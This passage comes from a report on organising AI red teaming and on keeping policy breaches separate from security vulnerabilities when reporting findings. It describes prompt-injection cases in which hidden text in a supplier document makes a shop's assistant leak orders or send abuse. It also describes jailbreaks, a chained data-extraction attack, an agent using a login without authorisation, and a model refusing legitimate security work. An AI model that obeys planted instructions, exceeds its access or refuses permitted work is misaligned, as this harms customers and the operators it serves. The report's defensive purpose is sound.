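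Yet Ren, Cheon and Li want red teaming to start early and continue throughout development, which would bring testers and developers closer together. Testers can work closely with developers and remain independent if the two groups share information but the testers control the test. A tester can attend design meetings and read the training notes, as long as the product director can't shorten her test, remove her findings or decide her pay.

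### Google's assurance evaluations

Google separates some of its evaluators from its developers. Its guidance *Evaluate model and system for safety*, last updated in November 2024, distinguishes "development evaluations" from "assurance evaluations". Development evaluations take place throughout training and measure a model against its launch criteria. Assurance evaluations usually take place at the end of a training run or at another milestone. A group outside the model development team conducts them for governance and review, strictly controls the test data, and passes only "high-level insights" back into training.

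The restriction protects the test because a model trained on the test questions may learn those questions without learning to handle similar ones, a problem known as overfitting. For example, suppose evaluators send the shop's assistant 1,000 prompts and it replies abusively to 50. If the evaluators hand over those 50 prompts, the developers can train the assistant until it answers every one politely. It will get a perfect score, but customers who word their questions differently may still receive abuse about 5% of the time. If the evaluators report only that the assistant tends to become abusive about refunds, the developers have to write their own examples. A better score on the original 1,000 prompts would then be some evidence that they had fixed the general problem.

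The same restriction would make many security findings hard to fix. An engineer who knows only that the assistant sometimes leaks can't close the leak in case B, where hidden text makes the assistant forward an order history. She needs the document, the log and the permissions. But overfitting can affect security too, because a filter that blocks one hidden instruction may miss the same instruction in different words. The evaluators could give her one working attack and keep 19 variations for the retest.

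Google's assurance evaluations cover its safety policies as well as dangerous capabilities, including persuasion, biological hazards and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity tests measure how much a model could help an attacker, not whether an attacker could hijack it. So although Google has two red teams, this arrangement separates evaluators from developers, not policy evaluation from security evaluation.

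### Legal rules on independence and competence

The European code sets rules on the independence and competence of evaluators, and an Illinois law does the same for auditors, but neither requires different people to do policy and security work. Both apply to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to businesses that buy them.

The European code is voluntary, as CSET notes, and is meant to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, its Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. To meet part of the chapter's rule on responsibilities, a company can put an executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk, including risk assessments. Smaller companies need only give at least one executive the monitoring job, and the chapter does not repeat the ban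 on that executive also running the product.

The European Commission's code goes further by requiring companies to have each model tested by independent external evaluators as well as by their own staff. Companies can skip the external evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and proper information security. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which helps to keep the test data out of training. Smaller companies can ask the EU's AI Office for help.

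The code requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, which, if anything, favours mixed teams. Suggested qualifications include a PhD or three years' relevant work. For most risks and methods, it gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate time to prepare and run an evaluation.

The code puts model evaluations and the company's own security in different appendices. Evaluations cover risks such as chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, while the security rules are mainly about stopping people from stealing the model. But evaluators also have to test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks. The code separates testing the model from protecting the company's systems, and the same person could work on both.

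In the US, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual independent audits, from 2028, of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models exceed a set computing-power threshold. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models.

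An Illinois auditor will check whether the developer complies with the Act, but might not test the model. The audit covers the developer's procedures for assessing catastrophic risk and for securing unreleased models, so one firm can review both. The auditor also has to assess whether the developer has given senior staff enough power to carry out the rules. A good auditor might therefore notice if a product director could overrule the testers.

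In a July briefing, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. It notes that comparable laws in California and New York make large developers describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but do not require an audit. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, described the Illinois law that month as the only AI law in the country that requires an audit, and pointed to a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress as a sign that others were considering such a requirement.

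An auditor's independence also depends on who reads the report. Under the Illinois law, the developer receives it, redacts it within certain limits and publishes the rest. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. The developer may have good reason to redact an auditor's description of a security weakness in an unreleased model, but officials then have to rely largely on the developer's explanation of what it removed.

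### What a team of four can do

With four testers, the shop can't form two proper teams, hire an outside auditor every year and keep a clinician on staff, but it can still get some of the benefits of separation. The suggestions below are untested, but trying them would take few resources.

The team should answer to somebody who doesn't run the product. In a small company that may have to be the owner, who presumably also wants to launch on time. It would help to agree in advance when she can stop a test, for example if it threatens real customers' data, and to record her reasons whenever she does.

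The four can also rotate the job of grading. Each week, one of them stops testing and rules on what the other three found, once under the content policy and once under the security rules. Everyone spends a quarter of their time grading, and nobody grades their own work. The four may judge borderline findings differently, so they should keep a shared record of those rulings, and each new grader should regrade a few old findings before starting. It may be harder to stop graders from being lenient out of politeness, since a tester who rejects a colleague's favourite finding knows that he will be grading hers the following week.

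For disputed cases, the shop could borrow a grader from its policy or legal staff. At four minutes per transcript, she could read 30 in a weekly two-hour session. Someone who drafts contracts will probably be good at judging whether a ban on "abuse" covers an insult to a courier. But a lawyer may hesitate to write down that the company broke its own rules, so the shop should make clear that she decides only whether a reply broke them, and that someone else decides what to do about it.

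If the shop can afford only one outside skill, it should buy the one its four staff know least about. Four former hackers might pay a clinician to read conversations with distressed customers. Four policy specialists would do better to hire a penetration tester for two weeks before a major release, because none of them could learn that job in time. The contract should require the tester to hand over the logs and the steps for repeating each attack, so that the four can run it again after the next update. The Illinois rule on payment is worth copying, because a fee for each vulnerability encourages inflated counts, and a tester who hopes a clean report will bring repeat business may not look very hard.

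## How a report can keep the two judgements apart

A spreadsheet entry that reads "jailbreak, high" could mean that the prompt was ingenious, that the reply was vile, or that the user gained access to something private. The person who wrote it probably knew which, but an engineer reading it a month later doesn't, and may look for a hole in the permissions when the fault is in the model's behaviour. A form with a separate line for each of these would prevent much of the confusion, whoever filled it in. The form can't supply missing expertise, but it can show that nobody with the right training assessed the reply.

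### Microsoft's record format

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each of their five published case studies in the same format. "System" is the product or model tested, and "actor" is the person the testers imitated. "Tactics, techniques and procedures" covers what the testers did, from the broad stage of an attack to the steps for repeating it. "Weakness" is the fault that made the failure possible, and "impact" is the harm that could follow. Where possible, the testers take the names of tactics and techniques from MITRE ATLAS and from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of security attacks.

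Recording the procedure and the impact separately keeps the method apart from its consequence. When Microsoft's testers got forbidden content out of a vision model by overlaying instructions on an image, they recorded the overlay under procedure and "generation of illegal content" under impact. A far more elaborate attack with the same result would have the same impact. The team also plans by starting from an impact and working backwards to the attacks that might cause it, so it is less likely to spend time on clever attacks that harm nobody.

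The actor can be someone other than an attacker, such as the "average user" in the test for gender stereotypes. The testers sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand. The format would also fit case A, in which the shop's assistant used a slur in reply to a plain question about a parcel.

However, the vocabulary comes from security and suits harmless users badly. For the chatbot that talked to people in distress, the tactic is listed as "defense evasion", although a grieving person isn't trying to evade anything. Security weaknesses are also described much more precisely. The flaw in the video product is listed as CWE-918, the catalogue number for a well-known kind of fault, while the weakness in the distress case is listed as "improper LLM safety training", which could describe almost any bad reply.

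The five records also contain no ruling, so a reader has to infer the kind of failure and can get it wrong by relying on the actor. In one case, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether it could run scams by voice. The actor is a scammer, but he is the model's user and doesn't cross any boundary that its owner set around data or actions. The model broke a rule about what it may help people do. Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage other teams to treat the format as modular, and the most important additions are the two rulings, their severity and the name of whoever made them.

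### Questions for the whole exercise

Some facts apply to the whole test rather than to a single finding. Feffer and colleagues reviewed published accounts of six red-team exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and found no standard for what to report. Only three of the six led to public examples of harmful behaviour. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what their experts cost. All six exercises found problems and none led the developer to withhold the model, but it was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems.

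They propose a list of questions in response. Before a test, the organisers should state which version of the system they are testing, which safeguards are on, what the threat model is, how much risk they will accept and what would count as success. During the test, they should record who is on the team, what instructions, time and access the testers have, and whether those resources resemble a real adversary's. Afterwards, they should record who may read the results, what the exercise cost, who must carry out each fix and how anyone will know whether it worked.

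The answers would help a reader interpret a clean result. If the shop's testers never opened a supplier's document, the report should state that. Feffer and colleagues also want reports to identify significant risks that the team knowingly left out. The list covers who attacks the system and who repairs it, but has no explicit question about who judges the results.

Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they studied. People disagree about the definition or danger of "dissentive" risks, such as hate speech. "Consentive" risks, such as leaking private information, are those they think everyone would reject in any context. They counted 69 papers on dissentive risks, 19 on consentive ones, 14 on both and two on neither. This distinction is similar to the one between policy and security, but not the same. For example, they class writing phishing messages as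 consentive, but a model that writes one at its user's request has broken a content policy without exposing anyone's data. A report should give the wording of the rule beside any ruling on a disputed harm, because readers may otherwise assume different rules.

### A form for reporting flaws

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and designed a new form after consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Experts who receive reports wanted detail, while those who write them wanted a short form, so the new form has six required fields and shows others only where they apply.

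Their definition of a flaw draws on earlier work, including a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers. It covers any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This breadth helps when a report arrives, because an outsider doesn't have to know which team will want it, but it is less helpful when a team has to rule on the report. Their sample report describes an attack that extracted part of a model's internal weights, and its "policy violation" field includes the "implicit expectation" that weights stay secret. On that reading, every vulnerability is also a policy violation, and the field no longer separates the two. The shop should therefore require the field to contain either a numbered clause of its content policy or the word "none".

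The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers sort reports into four kinds: real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. But the question about intent is a poor guide to whether a security boundary failed. Someone with bad intent could use either a bomb recipe or the hidden text that leaks an order history in case B, but only the hidden text gets an outsider past the shop's permissions.

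Other features of the form are worth copying. Reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a chatbot's flattery may look trivial in one conversation but matter a good deal across millions. At developers' request, the form asks for the model's version and how the user accessed it, which most existing forms don't. It also asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If so, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and stops, since even keeping the evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster decisions.

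### One entry with two rulings

The entry below combines these sources with the arguments for separate rulings. No organisation is known to use it in this form, and its results are invented. Ana grades policy at the shop, and Ben and Carl test security, though Ben ran all four tests here. The columns are the four cases used throughout.

| Field | A: slur | B: leaked orders | C: abusive email | D: pirate |
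|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester did | Asked when a parcel would arrive, 200 times | Hid an instruction in a supplier's document, 20 times | Hid a different instruction in the same document, 20 times | Typed a long prompt about dialect, 10 times |
| What happened | 2 replies contained a slur | 6 polite emails took a test customer's orders to an outside address | 5 abusive emails reached a test customer | 9 replies in pirate dialect, seen only by the tester |
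| Policy clause and ruling | Clause 1, slurs: breach | None: no breach | Clause 2, abuse: breach | None: no breach |
| Policy severity | High | – | Medium | – |
| Security boundary and ruling | None crossed: no vulnerability | Outsiders may not see orders or direct email: vulnerability | Outsiders may not direct email: vulnerability | None crossed: no vulnerability shown |
| Security severity | – | High | Medium | – |
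| Who ruled | Ana on policy, Carl on security | Ana on policy, Carl on security | Ana on policy, Carl on security | Ana on policy, Carl on security |
| Disagreement | Ben would rate it medium because it is rare | None | Ben would rate the hijacking high | Ben considers any override a vulnerability |
| Who must act | The model's developer | The engineer who sets permissions | That engineer, and whoever runs the abuse filter | Nobody, unless the prompt also opens orders |

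The first two lines contain only facts. Ben writes that an email went to an outside address, without calling it a devastating attack, and attaches the document and the log. Ana and Carl then have to name a clause or a boundary before they can record a failure. In case A, Carl can't name a boundary, so the slur never enters the security queue. In case B, the email's polite wording doesn't affect his answer, because his line concerns who received it. In case D, the two days spent on the prompt appear only under what the tester did, where they can't raise the severity.

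Whoever makes a judgement should write "not judged" if they lack the evidence or knowledge to decide, because a reader could mistake a blank line for a pass. If Ana can't tell whether a reply about dieting is dangerous, writing "not judged" lets the shop know it needs to find a clinician. If she wrote "no breach", the shop would take no further action.

The severity ratings are words because readers might average numeric scores, even though a medium policy breach and a medium vulnerability have little in common. An organisation that already scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10 can keep doing so, as long as it doesn't score policy breaches on the same scale.

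If the organisation has only one tester, her name will appear beside both judgements and beside the record of what the tester did. The entry is still useful because readers can see that nobody else checked her work. If an agent misbehaved without an attacker's involvement, as the assistant did when it used a supplier's login, the organisation can add a line for unauthorised conduct.

Testers won't fill in nine lines for each of 140 flagged transcripts. The shop could group repeats of the same failure into one entry with a count, as the table does, and ask for the later lines only when one of the rulings is a failure. A rushed tester may still type "none" twice to finish sooner. Carl can find out how often that happens by occasionally regrading a few entries from the attached evidence.

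### Why pooled totals mislead

Suppose the shop's first report lists 36 minor policy breaches and four serious vulnerabilities. The developer spends a month on fixes, and the testers repeat the tests.

| | First report | After fixes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor policy breaches | 36 | 6 | −83% |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Pooled total | 40 | 10 | −75% |

"Findings down 75%" is accurate, but an attacker can still do everything he could do a month ago. Leaving the vulnerabilities alone may even have made the pooled figure fall faster, because rewording the assistant's instructions removes a dozen rude replies in an afternoon, while redesigning its permissions takes weeks.

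Weighting the findings doesn't solve this. If each vulnerability counts as ten minor breaches, the total falls 39%, from 76 to 46. If each counts as a hundred, it falls 7%, from 436 to 406. The director could get almost any headline figure by choosing the weight, and the engineer couldn't learn from any of them that four vulnerabilities are still open.

Even a separate count of vulnerabilities doesn't show whether they are the same ones as before. The four in the second report might be the original four, or the developer might have fixed those and introduced four others. These cases call for different responses, so the shop should give each finding a permanent number and report which ones are fixed, still open and new.

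A report should also give the number of attempts behind each count. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation online, gives an example in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026). A test that produces 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts has a failure rate of 50%, while one that produces 500 in 10 million has a rate of 0.005%. The group adds that a count may rise because testers have become better at finding failures, and that a change in the count means little unless the testing is comparable. Its members have an interest in discouraging people from counting their failures, but the arithmetic is right, and it also applies to counts that make a system look better. If the shop's testers found 36 breaches in 1,200 prompts the first time and six in 200 the second, the breach rate was 3% both times.

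The Technology Coalition also separates harmful outputs that testers provoke from those that users encounter, and the shop's table should do the same. A slur that Ben provoked on a test account may break the same clause as one that a customer read, but the shop needs to apologise only to the customer.

### What developers report in 2026

AI companies' system cards already keep the two judgements largely apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one chapter on "model safety" and another on "robustness". The main measure in the safety chapter is the safe completion rate, for which OpenAI checks whether its safety policies disallow the model's replies or actions. The robustness chapter covers jailbreaks and prompt injection.

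OpenAI therefore separates ordinary requests from attacks, which isn't quite the same as separating policy from security. A jailbreak is an attack, but OpenAI scores its adaptive jailbreak tests by whether the reply could meaningfully help with a harmful request, which is a judgement about content. Readers need both chapters to see how well Astra keeps to its content policy.

The denominators also differ within the robustness chapter. In the adaptive jailbreak tests, an automated attacker gets a budget of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it resists every one. For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI averages the model's success over individual queries and reports that it rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it was. These per-query figures don't measure how often an attacker who could keep trying would succeed.

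An attack success rate is useless without the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, show. According to VentureBeat, prompt injection never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. One could defend 0%, 17.8% or 78.6% as the model's attack success rate. A reader also can't calculate the 78.6% from the 17.8%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

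A report of zero successful attacks also needs to give the number of tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later model's browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. Attackers don't choose their attacks at random, so even that limit is optimistic.

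Anthropic groups its results under different headings from OpenAI's. Its cards for Opus 4.6 and later Opus models put prompt injection under "agentic safety", next to malicious use of agents, which is mostly a matter of policy.

A shared heading can lead a report to combine the two judgements into one verdict. In June, Anthropic summarised Claude Sonnet 5 as an improvement over its predecessor in agentic safety, especially in resisting prompt injection. The next sentence added that in cyber-related tests of Anthropic's coding tool, the new model refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused legitimate ones more often. A customer who read only the first sentence would have expected a better coding assistant and might have got one that turned down legitimate security work.

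Developers name the grader for some tests, as Anthropic does for the political tests and browser attacks in its card for Opus 5. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare scores from earlier cards with those in the new one. If the grader's name and version appeared beside each score, readers could see which comparisons a change had made unreliable. OpenAI's card also begins with a dated list of changes, one of which corrects health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted. The shop should correct its own entries in the same way and keep the old ruling visible, since people may already have acted on it.

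### Harms that combine

One could object that separate lines split up a harm that is worse as a whole. In case C, Ana sees a rude email and Carl sees a hijacking that exposed no data, so each rates it medium. But neither rating covers the combined harm. The customer gets abuse that appears to come from the shop, and the person who wrote it could send the same to everyone the assistant emails. If he sent it to someone who had told the assistant that she was thinking of hurting herself, it might kill her.

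Minor findings can also combine into a serious one. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a Microsoft operation in which testers first used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script to run those functions, and the script extracted private user data. A tester who reported only the first step might have recorded that the assistant mentioned some function names, with no policy breach and a low security rating.

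This objection is fair, but the shop can meet it without going back to a single rating. It can add a line for combined harm, which Ana and Carl fill in together whenever both rulings are failures or one finding makes another possible. The combined rating should be at least as high as the higher of the two separate ratings, and it can exceed both. For case C they might write "high: a stranger can abuse any customer in the shop's name". The separate ratings stay underneath, so the engineer still knows that the permissions need work and the model's developer still knows about the insults. For a chain of findings, the shop would open one entry for the whole attack and list the numbers of the findings involved.

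A combined rating, unlike a pooled total, concerns one event. The "high" rating for case C describes what can happen to a customer, while a total of 40 does not describe any particular event.

The extra line helps only if somebody notices the connection. If Ana reads only the policy findings and Carl only the security ones, neither will see that a harmless list of function names from Monday made Thursday's leak possible. One person should read all the entries each week, including those with two rulings of "no", and have enough time to open the logs.
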